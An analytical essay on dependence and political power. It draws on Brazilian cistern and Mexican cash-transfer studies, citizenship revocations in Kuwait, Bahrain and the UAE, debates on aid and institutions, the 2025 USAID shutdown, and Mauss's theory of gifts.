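Where brokers cannot see how people vote, voters may show their loyalty in other ways. Brazil's electronic voting machines keep votes secret, so many people declare their support in public by wearing a candidate's shirt, hanging up a flag or painting a wall of their house. These declarations are convincing because they are risky, since if the candidate loses, the winner knows who supported an opponent and can refuse them benefits.

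### Water cisterns in north-east Brazil

Rural north-east Brazil has frequent droughts, and many people there turn to local politicians for water, medicine and medical treatment. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether politicians would have less influence over people who had their own water supply.

The researchers worked with a Brazilian organisation that had been building cisterns in the region since 2003. They found 1,308 households with neither piped drinking water nor a cistern, in 425 neighbourhoods across 40 municipalities. They randomly chose 189 neighbourhoods, with 615 households, to receive cisterns from January 2012, while the other 693 households received nothing from the project. Each concrete tank cost about $1,000, collected rain from the roof and held 16,000 litres. It could also store water from delivery trucks. A foreign aid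 agency paid for the tanks, and local politicians had no say in who got one.

Some cisterns arrived late, and other organisations built cisterns for some of the comparison households. By the end of 2012, 67.5 per cent of the households assigned a cistern had one, compared with 20.2 per cent of the others. The researchers compared the groups as originally assigned, so their results probably understate the effect of owning a cistern.

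| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of being assigned a cistern |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a politician for a private benefit | 17.7% | down 3.0 percentage points |
| Asked for a private benefit other than water | 14.6% | down 2.7 points |
| Asked for a private benefit, among people who spoke to a politician at least monthly | 28.5% | down 10.9 points |
| Voted for a mayor seeking re-election | not directly observed | down 10.1 points |

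People with cisterns asked for less help, even with things unrelated to water. They also reported better health and fewer symptoms of depression, although they were no wealthier. Requests fell as much in 2013, when there was no local election, as in 2012.

The researchers could not see anyone's vote either, so they compared voting machines in the same polling station that served different numbers of people from the cistern neighbourhoods. They used 909 machines in the 21 municipalities where the mayor was standing for re-election. For each additional person assigned a cistern, the mayor got about 0.1 fewer votes and the challengers about 0.1 more, while turnout did not change. The estimate is imprecise and depends on adjustments for relatives and neighbours who might have shared the water, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

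Votes for the mayor fell by more than requests did. Bobonis and colleagues' comparison of clientelism to insurance may explain why. Everyone who is insured pays premiums, but only people who have had bad luck make a claim. Similarly, a family that asked for nothing in 2012 might still have voted for the mayor in case a child fell ill in 2013, so he could influence people he had not yet helped.

The experiment is unusually direct evidence about dependence because politicians did not treat the recipients differently. The project built an average of only 14 cisterns in municipalities of about 49,000 people, too few for mayors to change their strategy. Politicians visited the cistern households as often as the others and were just as likely to offer them handouts. The recipients also did not start to see their mayor as less honest or competent. The difference was that they had another source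 of something they needed, which is one of the ways Emerson described to reduce a power advantage.

However, a cistern makes a family better off as well as less dependent, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. The researchers would have needed a third group that got the same amount of water from the mayor, at his discretion. They also could not tell what politicians would do if everyone had a cistern.

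In *A Comment on "Vulnerability and Clientelism" (2022)*, Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom (2023) reproduced the main results but questioned whether clientelism explained them. The original study had treated anyone who spoke to a politician at least monthly as likely to be in a clientelist relationship. When Ma and colleagues counted only people with more frequent contact, the difference between them and everyone else was no longer statistically significant. In *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2023) objected that this put people with monthly contact into the comparison group. When they separated the groups, requests fell by 16.3 points among people with monthly contact and by 7.5 points among those with weekly or daily contact. Ma and colleagues found the reply convincing. A little surprisingly, the effect was not larger among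 the people closest to politicians, though the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

### Cash paid under published rules

Mexico and Brazil have both paid millions of poor families under national rules. Mexico's programme, Progresa, began in 1997 and paid poor rural mothers an average of about $35 a month if their children attended school and the family had medical check-ups. According to De La O's *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, an earlier Mexican poverty fund had been better at winning support for the governing party, the PRI, than at reducing poverty. Progresa's designers therefore published the rules for allocating the money and set up an agency that bypassed state governors. From 1998, everything they sent to recipients included a notice that no candidate could grant or withhold benefits.

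The government had randomly chosen 320 villages to join in 1998 and made another 186 wait until January 2000. De La O compared voting in the two groups in the July 2000 presidential election. Turnout was 5 percentage points higher in areas with early villages, and the share of adults who voted for the PRI was 3.7 points higher. She doubted that threats explained this, because by then both groups were receiving payments that a politician could have threatened to stop.

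Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, concluded that there was no such effect. De La O had matched villages to voting precincts by name, although the census and electoral offices often used different names for the same village. Imai and colleagues showed that this put one town of more than 100,000 people into a precinct whose actual villages had 97 inhabitants in total. When they matched by map coordinates instead, the effects on turnout and the PRI's vote were no longer statistically significant. They also found that a large Mexican health insurance programme had not helped incumbents.

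The corrected data are more trustworthy, but the Progresa experiment can show only that 21 months of payments won the PRI no more votes than six months did. It cannot rule out that both groups were grateful. Zucco found that cash transfers in Brazil helped presidential candidates from whichever party was in power, but did not create lasting loyalty to that party. *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* cites a 2021 review by Araújo which found that such programmes generally increase incumbents' share of the vote.

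Even if the transfers did win votes, that would not make them clientelist. A mother who votes for the government because it pays her is judging its record, like a driver who votes for it because it repaired the roads. She can also vote against it later without losing the money. Progresa's recipients kept their payments, under new programme names, when the PRI lost the presidency in 2000 and again when it returned to power in 2012. A later government abolished the programme for everyone in 2019.

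Published rules protect recipients only if local officials have to follow them. Municipal liaison officers helped run the Mexican programme, organising meetings and telling people when they would be paid, under rules that kept them out of politics. The federal government dropped the post from its rules in 2008 without properly reassigning the work, and restored it in 2010. *Voter coercion and pro-poor redistribution in rural Mexico* (Filipovich, Niño-Zarazúa and Santillán Hernández, 2021) compares communities that had the programme with similar ones that did not, in places where the previous election had been very close. The vote share of the party holding the mayor's office rose by about 10.5 per cent after the post was dropped, then fell by 6.4 per cent after it was restored.

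Filipovich and colleagues infer that mayors had used the gap in the rules to pressure recipients. They did not observe any threats, and the pattern appeared only for mayors from the party that then governed Mexico. But recipients had previously complained that liaison officers told them how to vote, so the inference is reasonable. The national payment formula stayed the same throughout, but a recipient may have cared less about it than about the official who told her when to collect her money.

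### Is a patron better than nobody?

Defenders of patronage can point out that it often helps people whom nobody else will help. In the Brazilian survey, a third of the requests to politicians were for health care and a quarter were for water. Politicians met about half of all requests. A sick person can't wait for the government to build a better clinic. The sociologist Javier Auyero, who studied Peronist brokers in a shantytown near Buenos Aires in the 1990s, found that the people closest to the brokers described them as caring friends rather than buyers of votes. Brokers know who is ill or out of work, while officials in a distant ministry may not.

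Patrons also have to compete for votes, but for most of the time between elections a family in trouble had little of the choice of benefactors that Taylor wanted for recipients of charity. In the comparison group of the cistern experiment, 7.0 per cent of people got help from an incumbent in the election year and 5.6 per cent from a challenger. The year after, 3.9 per cent got help from a politician in office, but only 0.4 per cent from one out of office.

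Patrons also do not necessarily help the neediest people. One Peronist broker had ten bags of food for about forty voters and gave them to those who complained most. A quiet widow who had always voted Peronist might have been hungrier, but under Stokes's model, the party would have no reason to give her anything. It also would not feed a hungry family that firmly supported the opposition.

A more serious objection is that patrons can gain from keeping people in need. The cistern study draws on a model by the economists Siwan Anderson, Patrick Francois and Ashok Kotwal. In the model, clientelist politicians undermine policies that would help the poor, because people with secure support would have less reason to trade their votes for help. A mayor might deliver water by truck every summer while quietly opposing a pipeline, and constituents who needed the deliveries would find it hard to vote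 him out for it.

If a government simply got rid of brokers, Rosa would have no medicine and her son would be worse off. The cisterns met a need that people had been taking to politicians, and nobody had to vote for a particular candidate to get one. It is fairer to compare a patron with the cisterns than with no help at all.

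## Gulf oil states and the withdrawal of benefits from dissenters

Brazil's mayors needed votes and most governments need taxes, but the governments of Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) get much of their income from oil and gas. They support their citizens far more generously than Brazil's mayors could with water trucks, and they can end that support by revoking someone's citizenship. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of more than 70,000 people since March 2024.

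### Living on oil instead of taxes

Oil that costs a few dollars a barrel to pump may sell for many times that. Economists call the difference *rent*, because it comes from owning something scarce rather than from producing something. A *rentier state* gets its revenue mainly from rent rather than from taxing its people's work. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani (1987) developed the idea in *The Rentier State*. Beblawi defined a rentier state as one where rent dominates the economy and comes from abroad, the government receives it directly, and only a few people are involved in producing it. Luciani set the threshold at about 40 per cent of government revenue from oil or other foreign sources.

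A government that needs taxes has to persuade people to pay them, and taxpayers tend to want a say in return. Selling oil can free a government from that bargain, letting it hand out jobs, houses and free services in the hope that people will accept them in place of political rights. Luciani added that citizens of such a state have little reason to organise. A taxpayer who dislikes a policy must join with others to oppose it, but someone living on distributed oil money may do better by seeking a larger share for herself.

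In Emerson's terms, the government has a small stake in anything its citizens could withhold, including their labour and their taxes. A UN expert quoted in UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination* (2026) said that migrants make up 85 per cent of Kuwait's labour force. Kuwait's economy therefore depends much less on its citizens' work than most economies do, and the same might be true of an economy run on AI.

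### What citizens receive

According to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait allocates 3.9 bln dinars for subsidies in 2026-27 fiscal year*, the state plans to spend 3.9 billion dinars (about $12.7 billion) on subsidies and other support. That is roughly $8,000 per citizen, although foreign residents also benefit from the cheap fuel and electricity, which account for 45 per cent of the spending. The budget also includes 964 million dinars for education, 533 million for social support such as welfare payments and food subsidies, and 410 million for housing. It excludes government salaries, which most working Kuwaitis receive.

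The Times Kuwait's *A Kuwaiti generation born in prosperity* describes free schooling up to university and lifelong medical care. A citizen can borrow up to 70,000 dinars (about $228,000) to buy or build a home, according to Kuwait Government Online's *Purchase Loans*. A man marrying for the first time can also get 6,000 dinars, of which he keeps 2,000 as a gift and repays the rest without interest at 50 dinars a month. Kuwait Government Online's *Social Loans (Marriage Loan)* specifies that his bride must normally be Kuwaiti.

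Bahrain has less oil and gives its citizens less. It offers them free schools and health care, subsidised housing and, since 2019, 200 dinars (about $530) a month for unemployed graduates. The UAE also provides free schools and health care. In 2022 its federal government raised annual support for low-income citizens from 2.75 billion to 5 billion dirhams ($1.4 billion). A scheme called Nafis also tops up the pay of Emiratis in private firms by as much as 7,000 dirhams ($1,900) a month. None of the three countries has an income tax on wages.

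### Losing everything in one decision

If a critic's job, housing loan and children's schooling all depend on citizenship, a government can threaten all of them with one decree revoking her citizenship. To stop them one at a time, it would have to act separately against each and find a reason each time. The critic may also lose her passport and her right to live in the country, which makes it hard for her to stay or leave.

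In December 2011, the UAE revoked the citizenship of seven members of al-Islah, an Islamist association that had called for political reform. It accused them of threatening national security. One of them, Mohammed al-Siddiq, was serving a ten-year prison sentence in 2016 when officials also revoked the citizenship of three of his adult children.

Bahrain used the same power much more widely after the uprising of 2011, in which mainly Shia protesters challenged the Sunni monarchy. Yearly figures from the human rights institute CIHRS add up to 985 people stripped of citizenship between 2012 and 2019. Many lost it in mass trials on terrorism charges, including 115 people in a single case in May 2018, according to Global Voices' *Deprivation of nationality in the Gulf* (2026). In April 2019 the king restored the citizenship of 551 people. This left them better off, but his ability to restore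 citizenship by decree shows that he still has a good deal of discretion over it.

On 27 April 2026, after Iran had attacked Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel, Bahrain revoked the citizenship of another 69 people. The interior ministry accused them of spying for foreign parties or glorifying Iran's attacks, though it said the list included relatives of the accused. Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026) reports that all 69 were Shia of Iranian descent and that 33 were children, the youngest 19 days old. At least 46 became stateless. Al-Monitor's *Stateless and forced into exile, Bahraini families stuck in limbo* (2026) notes that the government denies targeting people for their faith.

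Since 2019, Bahrain's cabinet has been able to revoke citizenship without a royal decree. In 2024 the king removed these decisions from the courts' jurisdiction, so nobody on the list could appeal.

### Kuwait's mass revocations

Kuwait's campaign is much larger, and most of it does not concern dissent. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites a count, based on decrees in the official gazette, of 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, or 4.6 per cent of all citizens. Kuwait revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people in June, at least 415 in October and 33 on 6 December. In August 2025 the interior minister put the total at close to 50,000, and the next month the government stopped announcing totals regularly, as Middle East Eye reported. Wives, children and grandchildren can lose a nationality they got through someone else. Estimates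 that include these relatives range from 200,000 to 300,000, but they rest partly on anonymous sources and are much less certain.

| People affected | Why they lost their citizenship |
|---|---|
| Alleged forgers | Officials say that they or their relatives used false papers |
| Alleged dual nationals | Kuwait does not allow a second nationality |
| Wives and widows of Kuwaiti men | The state withdrew nationality they had acquired by marriage |
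| People naturalised for exceptional service | The minister thought artists, for example, had not earned it |
| Children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers | Mothers can pass on nationality only in limited cases |
| Critics of the government | The state accuses them of undermining public order or the state |

Some of the fraud was real. In one account given to New Lines Magazine, a stateless shepherd gave three sheep to a member of the naturalisation committee, who put the shepherd's photograph on an application from a man nobody could locate. The state had also bent its own rules. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali, a member of the ruling family who hoped to become crown prince, practised a form of clientelism by having large numbers of Bedouin reclassified as original citizens because he needed friendly votes in parliament.

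New Lines Magazine concludes that most of the people who lost their Kuwaiti citizenship had obtained it legally. The largest group was women who had married Kuwaitis. In about two months from December 2024, 31,703 of these women lost their citizenship. Many had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti.

Kuwait's government says it is correcting the records. In August 2026 its delegation told the UN committee that it revoked nationality only on legal grounds, such as forged documents or conduct that undermined the country's social, economic or political situation. The delegation said that people who could not recover an earlier nationality would keep basic services, and that they and their families could still work, study and draw pensions. Kuwait let many of the women who lost their nationality keep their government jobs, with allowances and raises, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait approves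 full employment entitlements for female government workers stripped of citizenship*.

Those assurances matter, but the women now hold their benefits on different terms. A clause quoted in Arab Times' *Kuwait grants retirement to women affected by citizenship revocation* lets the Cabinet preserve some of their rights if it considers this in the public interest. The interior minister said women would get their privileges back only "if their security file is clean". A widow might therefore have moved from Lawton's position to Grantley's even if her pension is the same as before. Most of the women New Lines Magazine approached agreed to an interview, then withdrew or asked the magazine to delete their comments.

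Kuwaitis stripped of their nationality have little chance of overturning the decision. A grievance committee had received more than 5,000 complaints by May 2025, but it reports to the Cabinet that approved the revocations, according to Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality*. Kuwait's delegation told the UN that the state does review complaints, but bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* reports that a 2026 law made nationality decisions "sovereign acts" that courts cannot review.

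### Critics and their relatives

The political cases are few by comparison. On 28 July 2026 the blogger Mansoor Al-Muhareb took a list of demands for Kuwait's leaders to the Kuwaiti embassy in London. Nobody would accept it, and seven hours later Kuwait revoked his citizenship, along with that of four other exiled activists and a cleric convicted of inciting sectarian strife. *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, 2026) includes Al-Muhareb's complaint that the authorities gave him no reason. Local newspapers reported that the activists' posts had damaged the state's prestige and encouraged people to overthrow the government.

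An exile may no longer need a Kuwaiti salary or house, but his relatives may still need them. In May 2026 Kuwait revoked the citizenship of the 70-year-old father of Fawaz Al-Kathiri, an opposition figure abroad, and Al-Kathiri's brothers lost theirs as a result. The state had seized the family's assets a week earlier. A source close to the family told the Gulf Centre for Human Rights that the interior minister had threatened five times to revoke the father's citizenship unless he silenced his son. The centre's account, *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026), relies on the family's side. If it is accurate, the minister was using the father's dependence on the state to control a son who no longer depended on it.

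The larger campaign can put pressure on people who have never criticised anyone. In March 2024 Kuwait opened a hotline for reporting forgers and dual nationals, which also gave private citizens power over the people they could report. New Lines Magazine reported that a man had registered a boy who worked for him under the name of his own dead son. After the man died, his other sons repeatedly demanded thousands of dinars from the boy, by then an adult, to keep the secret. Another young Kuwaiti, whose family had broken no rules, calmly answered yes when asked whether he could wake up the next day and no longer be Kuwaiti.

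Few Kuwaitis criticise the campaign openly, perhaps for more than one reason. A former member of parliament blamed fear, and a young woman whose mother had lost her nationality thought people no longer trusted the opposition's leaders.

### Is oil to blame?

Events in Kuwait and Bahrain in 2011 suggest that benefits do not reliably prevent protest. Early that year Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food. In November protesters stormed the parliament building, and the prime minister soon resigned. Bahrain's king promised each family 1,000 Bahraini dinars (about $2,650) days before the uprising there. These grants went to critics and loyalists alike, so nobody had to refrain from protesting to receive one.

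Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Oil-rich countries are less democratic on average, but many were autocracies before anyone found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and if anything became more democratic.

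Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that such a long period hid an important change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until then, when many governments took over the industry. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, letting the effect of oil change at that point, and found that oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democracies since about 1980. Their reply is persuasive because rentier state theory concerns money that reaches the government. But a country's democracy score is weak evidence of how easily its government could cut off one family's benefits.

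Michael Herb argues in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) that Kuwait and the UAE have had similar oil wealth per citizen but very different parliaments. The UAE's national council only advises, and the rulers choose who may vote for half its members. Kuwait's elected assembly, which opened in 1963, could question ministers and force them out, and in 2006 it voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule. Herb traces the difference partly to Iraq's claim to Kuwait in 1961, which gave the emir a reason to seek popular support. Kuwait had been exporting oil since 1946, so oil income did not prevent a fairly strong parliament from developing.

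That parliament gave citizens only partial protection. Kuwait revoked the citizenship of several opponents in 2014, while the assembly was sitting. After the 2016 election some members tried to give judges power over revocation, but a pressure group helped defeat the attempt. In February 2024 Emir Meshal al-Ahmad dissolved the assembly for "offensive, undisciplined language", according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2024*. The mass revocations began the next month. In May he dissolved a newly elected assembly and suspended parts of the constitution.

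Norway had a constitution and a parliament from 1814, and all adults could vote from 1913. Companies found its first large oilfield in 1969, so the oil money went to a government that voters could already remove. Norway also kept taxing wages, and its oil fund now pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget. It is therefore not a rentier state in Luciani's sense, and we cannot tell how much of Norwegians' security comes from their older institutions and how much from the state's continuing need for taxes.

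Norwegians would also lose less if their citizenship were revoked, since membership of the national insurance scheme depends mainly on living or working in Norway. The country does revoke citizenship that people obtained by giving false information. Mahad Mahamud, a laboratory worker who the authorities said was from Djibouti rather than Somalia, was able to challenge the decision to revoke his in an Oslo court in 2017, though he lost.

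Kuwait's assembly was 61 years old when the emir closed it, so an institution's age is not enough to protect it. It also matters whether the ruler can govern without it. The emir had oil income, so he did not need parliament to persuade anyone to pay income tax.

### Prosperity without security

Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) cites Gulf media reports that Mahmoud Haidar, a billionaire, was among those who lost Kuwaiti citizenship in October 2026. A billionaire can probably find another country to live in. One mother who spoke to New Lines Magazine had lived on the state's allowance for widows and housewives, and after losing her nationality she did not know how she would pay the rent. A survey of living standards a year before they lost citizenship might not have counted either household as deprived.

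The magazine also interviewed a man from the Bidoon, Kuwait's long-standing stateless minority. He had a job and had learned to manage without a nationality. He thought he was much better off than people who had just lost theirs, because nothing worse could happen to him.

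## Foreign aid and accountability to donors

Kuwait's rulers can manage without income tax because foreigners buy their oil. Some poor countries' governments also get much of their revenue from abroad, but from donors, who can attach conditions or stop giving. Between 1990 and 1997, aid averaged more than 10 per cent of national income in 31 African countries, where nearly two-thirds of sub-Saharan Africans lived. A government that receives aid and a patient at a clinic the aid pays for may depend on the donor in quite different ways.

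### Whom officials answer to

Suppose a health minister wants to build fifty clinics. If taxes pay for them, voters may later ask why only thirty opened. If a donor pays, she has to satisfy the donor. Her best officials spend their time writing progress reports and meeting delegations, and voters may never learn what the clinics cost.

Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle (2006) argued in *An Aid-Institutions Paradox?* that aid can weaken a state even if every clinic it funds is useful. Like oil income, aid can make a government less reliant on its citizens' consent, which leaves it with less reason to invest in the effective public institutions that donors usually want to strengthen. Moss and his colleagues were concerned with large amounts of aid over many years. They thought donors could probably avoid the problem by paying for peacekeeping, debt relief, the eradication of endemic diseases,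 and other projects that benefit a whole region or the world.

Countries that receive a lot of aid tend to have weak institutions, but this weakness may be why they need aid. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) describe a link that runs both ways. Weak institutions let officials divert aid from its purpose, and money that a government does not have to raise in taxes may weaken its institutions further.

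Researchers who have tried to separate the two effects disagree. Stephen Knack, a World Bank economist, found in 2001 that countries receiving more aid tended to have worsening ratings for corruption and the rule of law, even after he adjusted for donors' tendency to help troubled countries. In 2016 Sam Jones and Finn Tarp found that aid had a small positive effect on political institutions, mainly because of steady funding meant to improve government. The evidence on taxes is also mixed. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2003 that governments collected about 28 cents less in revenue for each extra dollar of grants, but in 2011 Paul Clist and Oliver Morrissey found no reliable sign of this. Aid does not seem to damage institutions as a rule, though these averages could hide serious damage in a few countries.

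### Taxes and windfalls in Indonesia

The argument assumes that people watch a government more closely when they pay for it. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, tested this in Blora, a poor farming district in Java that gets most of its revenue from the central government and expected large oil and gas revenue. In the three months before the district's 2010 election, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages. Paler had randomly assigned each to a tax group or a windfall group.

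1. The canvasser paid each person for taking part. People in the tax group got 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) and people in the windfall group got 10,000, roughly half a day's wage for a farm labourer.
2. The person divided the cash among cards for household expenses such as clothes and education, which was meant to make the money feel like their own.
3. In the tax group, the canvasser took back 4,000 rupiah as a tax and put it on a board representing the district's budget, with 6,000 from other sources. In the windfall group, the canvasser put 10,000 rupiah of separate money on the board and explained that 8,000 of it stood for windfalls such as central government transfers and oil revenue.

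Everyone kept 10,000 rupiah and saw a budget of 10,000 rupiah, but only the tax group had contributed to that budget. Canvassers then showed half of each group the district's actual spending and told the other half unrelated facts about the district. People had guessed that about 55 per cent of the district's money went on services and programmes for citizens, but the true figure was 30 per cent.

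Finally, everyone got a postcard on which they could say they were satisfied with the district government or ask it to do a better job. They had 24 hours to take it to a mailbox, which was on average a ten-minute walk away.

| Outcome | Windfall group | Tax group |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to learn more about the district's budget | 76% | 81% |
| Returned the postcard | 79% | 78% |
| Complaints minus expressions of satisfaction, among people who had not seen the spending figures | 71% | 77% |
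| The same, among people who had seen them | 78% | 75% |

The differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant, but the other two could easily be due to chance. Paying the tax made people a little more curious about the budget. It also made them more willing to complain if they had not seen the spending figures, but no more likely to walk to the mailbox.

Seeing the figures increased interest in the budget by 7 or 8 percentage points in both groups, and made the windfall group complain roughly as much as the tax group. People who pay little tax may therefore still hold a government to account if someone shows them what it spends. A donor could help by sending its progress reports to the villages as well as to its head office.

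The tax was small and simulated, and years of real taxation might have a larger effect. The experiment also concerned oil money and central government transfers, so it is only indirect evidence about foreign aid. Other researchers reran the data and code behind the published version, *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT, which catalogues replications.

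### Conditions that donors do not enforce

Donors have also tried to change government policy directly. In the 1980s the World Bank and other lenders began offering *adjustment loans*, which gave a government money in return for reforms such as lowering trade barriers or privatising state companies. The Bank paid in instalments, so in principle it could withhold the next one if a government broke its promises.

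In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, Dollar and Svensson (2000) analysed 220 World Bank adjustment programmes from 1980 to 1995. The Bank's evaluation department, which is independent of its managers, judged that 36 per cent had failed. Success depended largely on domestic politics. Other things being equal, a recently elected government had about a 95 per cent chance of carrying out its reforms, compared with 65 per cent for an unelected leader who had been in power for 13 years. Political crises and deep ethnic divisions made failure more likely.

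The Bank's own efforts made no detectable difference to whether a loan succeeded. Successful loans had an average of 45 conditions and failed ones had 44. Staff spent about 50 per cent more time supervising the failed loans, apparently because they were trying to rescue loans that were already failing. To allow for this, Dollar and Svensson used differences in supervision that came from unrelated factors, such as a country's population, and still found no clear effect. But their estimates are imprecise, so supervision may have helped a little.

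Almost all the loans paid out in full, whether or not the government had met the conditions. A manager who failed to spend a country's allocation might get a smaller one the next year, and would probably have moved to another job by the time evaluators judged the reform a failure. The economist Paul Collier complained that Kenya had sold the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years, reversing it each time. In Emerson's terms, the Bank's own stake in lending gave borrowers some power over it. A government could need the money badly and still ignore the conditions, because it had good reason to doubt that the Bank would stop paying.

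Dollar and Svensson concluded that donors should "identify reformers not … create them". Conditions may still help a government that already wants to reform, because they make its promises harder to abandon. The study covered only countries that got loans, so it cannot show whether governments would have reformed less without the money.

### The American withdrawal of 2025

A government that can safely ignore a donor's conditions is still in trouble if the donor no longer wants to give. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Four days later, the State Department told organisations with existing American grants to stop work immediately. By March, his administration had ended most programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency, which had an annual budget of $42.8 billion, according to The Standard's *Humanitarian aid cuts could cause more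 children to die*. The agency closed in July.

Officials promised exemptions for life-saving work, but Global Issues' *The True Cost of America's Retreat* (2025) reports that the promised money did not arrive and that organisations had to use up their reserves or shut down programmes. Other donors could not easily replace American funding. The United States had provided 43 per cent of governments' humanitarian funding, according to *New research explores the impact of humanitarian aid cuts and delays*, from Oxford's School of Anthropology and Museum Ethnography.

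The order did not depend on how a patient behaved, so she could have done nothing to keep her medicine. She also had no legal claim to it, although contractors could sue over unpaid bills. Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen?* noted that a federal judge found in March that the shutdown of USAID was probably unconstitutional. An appeals court soon suspended his ruling. The case was about who in Washington had the power to close an agency.

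The effect on patients depended heavily on whether they could get drugs from another source. South Africa bought nearly all its own HIV drugs, so most patients there could still get them, although the country lost thousands of health workers whose salaries the United States had paid. In Kenya, changes to some surviving American programmes improved the supply of HIV medicines, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute. But the cancelled programmes had supported an estimated 2.3 million people on life-saving treatment. New Lines Magazine's *The Zero People Who Died After USAID Was Dismantled* reports that HIV care collapsed across northern Nigeria. In the camps of Borno State, where close to a million displaced people live, American-funded clinics had been the main source of HIV drugs for thousands of patients.

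Reporters have linked particular deaths to the cuts. The Associated Press found that more babies and pregnant women had died in Nepal after nutrition and prenatal care programmes lost their funding, and that children had died in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia after cuts to food and nutrition programmes (summarised in ABC News, *What to know about USAID*, 2026). *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes the deaths of three children, including a ten-year-old Nigerian boy, Abdullahi Ibrahim. The children's parents believe that the loss of American-funded medical services contributed to the deaths. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close USAID, have said that no deaths are linked to the cuts. We can rarely be certain that a particular child would have lived with the aid, but their claim is true only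 if every one of these accounts is wrong.

Nobody has reliably counted the deaths from humanitarian aid cuts. Kenny (2026), in *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts*, points out that representative data from humanitarian crises do not exist. The cuts also eliminated the jobs of many front-line workers who had recorded deaths. Some governments had relied on a donor for counts of their own citizens' deaths, so they lost much of that information when the money stopped.

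The widely quoted totals are therefore projections. In *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, Kenny and Sandefur (2025) estimated that the fall in spending might have caused between 500,000 and 1 million deaths, and that the larger fall in new commitments could cause between 670,000 and 1.6 million. They multiplied the money withdrawn by the average number of lives saved per dollar of aid. This may overstate the deaths, because officials gave some priority to preserving life-saving programmes. But the remaining money may have achieved less than before, partly because closing the agency might cost as much as $6 billion.

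UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths* reports a projection to 2030 that assumes the cuts continue. By late 2026 there was good evidence that people had died because of the cuts, but no good evidence of how many.

### Lives saved and people left exposed

Defenders of aid can reply that saving lives matters more than avoiding dependence. A study in *The Lancet* estimated that USAID prevented 91 million deaths in the first two decades of this century, about 30 million of them among children under five. The magazine *Reason* calls that figure absurd because it seems too large compared with the total fall in the world's death rate. That comparison does not disprove the estimate, because ageing populations raise the death rate and hide some of the progress. Even if the true number were a tenth as large, USAID would have prevented about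 9 million deaths.

Anyone estimating the benefits of aid has to decide what would have happened without it. The Center for Global Development distinguishes between the number of lives that American money saved and the number of additional deaths that would have occurred without it. The second number can be smaller, because another government or charity might have paid for the same vaccines. It can also be larger if American money encouraged others to spend more.

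The people whom aid helps most are often the people who depend on it most, because both the benefit and the dependence are greater when nobody else would provide the same help. If a patient's own government would have bought her drugs, American aid did less for her, and she was in less danger when it stopped. A patient with no other source of drugs owed her life to the aid and had no replacement when it stopped.

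A woman in Borno who took American-funded HIV drugs for ten years was much better off than she would have been without them. Throughout those years, someone in Washington could have stopped her supply at a few days' notice. A six-month reserve in the camp, a second supplier or a binding promise of a year's notice would have helped protect her, but giving her fewer drugs would not. Moss and colleagues may have been right that fighting endemic diseases does little damage to a country's institutions, but patients can still depend heavily on such programmes.

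The United States now sends more of its health aid directly to foreign governments, in exchange for concessions such as access to health data that could help detect outbreaks. American officials say this is more efficient, and a government that runs its own clinics may be more accountable to its citizens for them than a foreign charity would be. But a health minister who refuses an American condition now has much less reason to expect the money to continue than Kenya had with the World Bank. Kenya could promise the Bank the same reform four times in return for loans because it expected the Bank to keep lending.

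## Gifts, shame and self-respect

Kenya could offer the World Bank another promise in return for another loan, but a patient who takes free medicine for ten years usually has nothing to offer the people who pay for it. Blau thought that people in her position end up complying with their benefactors' wishes in return. Receiving help may also change what they think of themselves, even if nobody ever asks them for anything.

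### Gifts that nobody returns

In *The Gift*, a French essay from the 1920s, Mauss (2002) compared gift-giving in Polynesia, Melanesia, the American north-west and ancient legal codes. He found obligations to give, to accept gifts and to give something back. Refusing to give or to accept was like declaring war. In some places the return had to be larger than the gift, and anyone who failed to make it lost honour.

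Tamati Ranaipiri, a Maori expert, used an example to explain the duty to give something in return for a gift. You give me a valuable object without naming a price, and I later give it to someone else. When he gives me something in exchange, I have to pass it on to you, because it is the spirit (*hau*) of your gift. If I kept it, I might fall ill or die. Mauss concluded that the giver keeps a hold over whoever accepts the gift.

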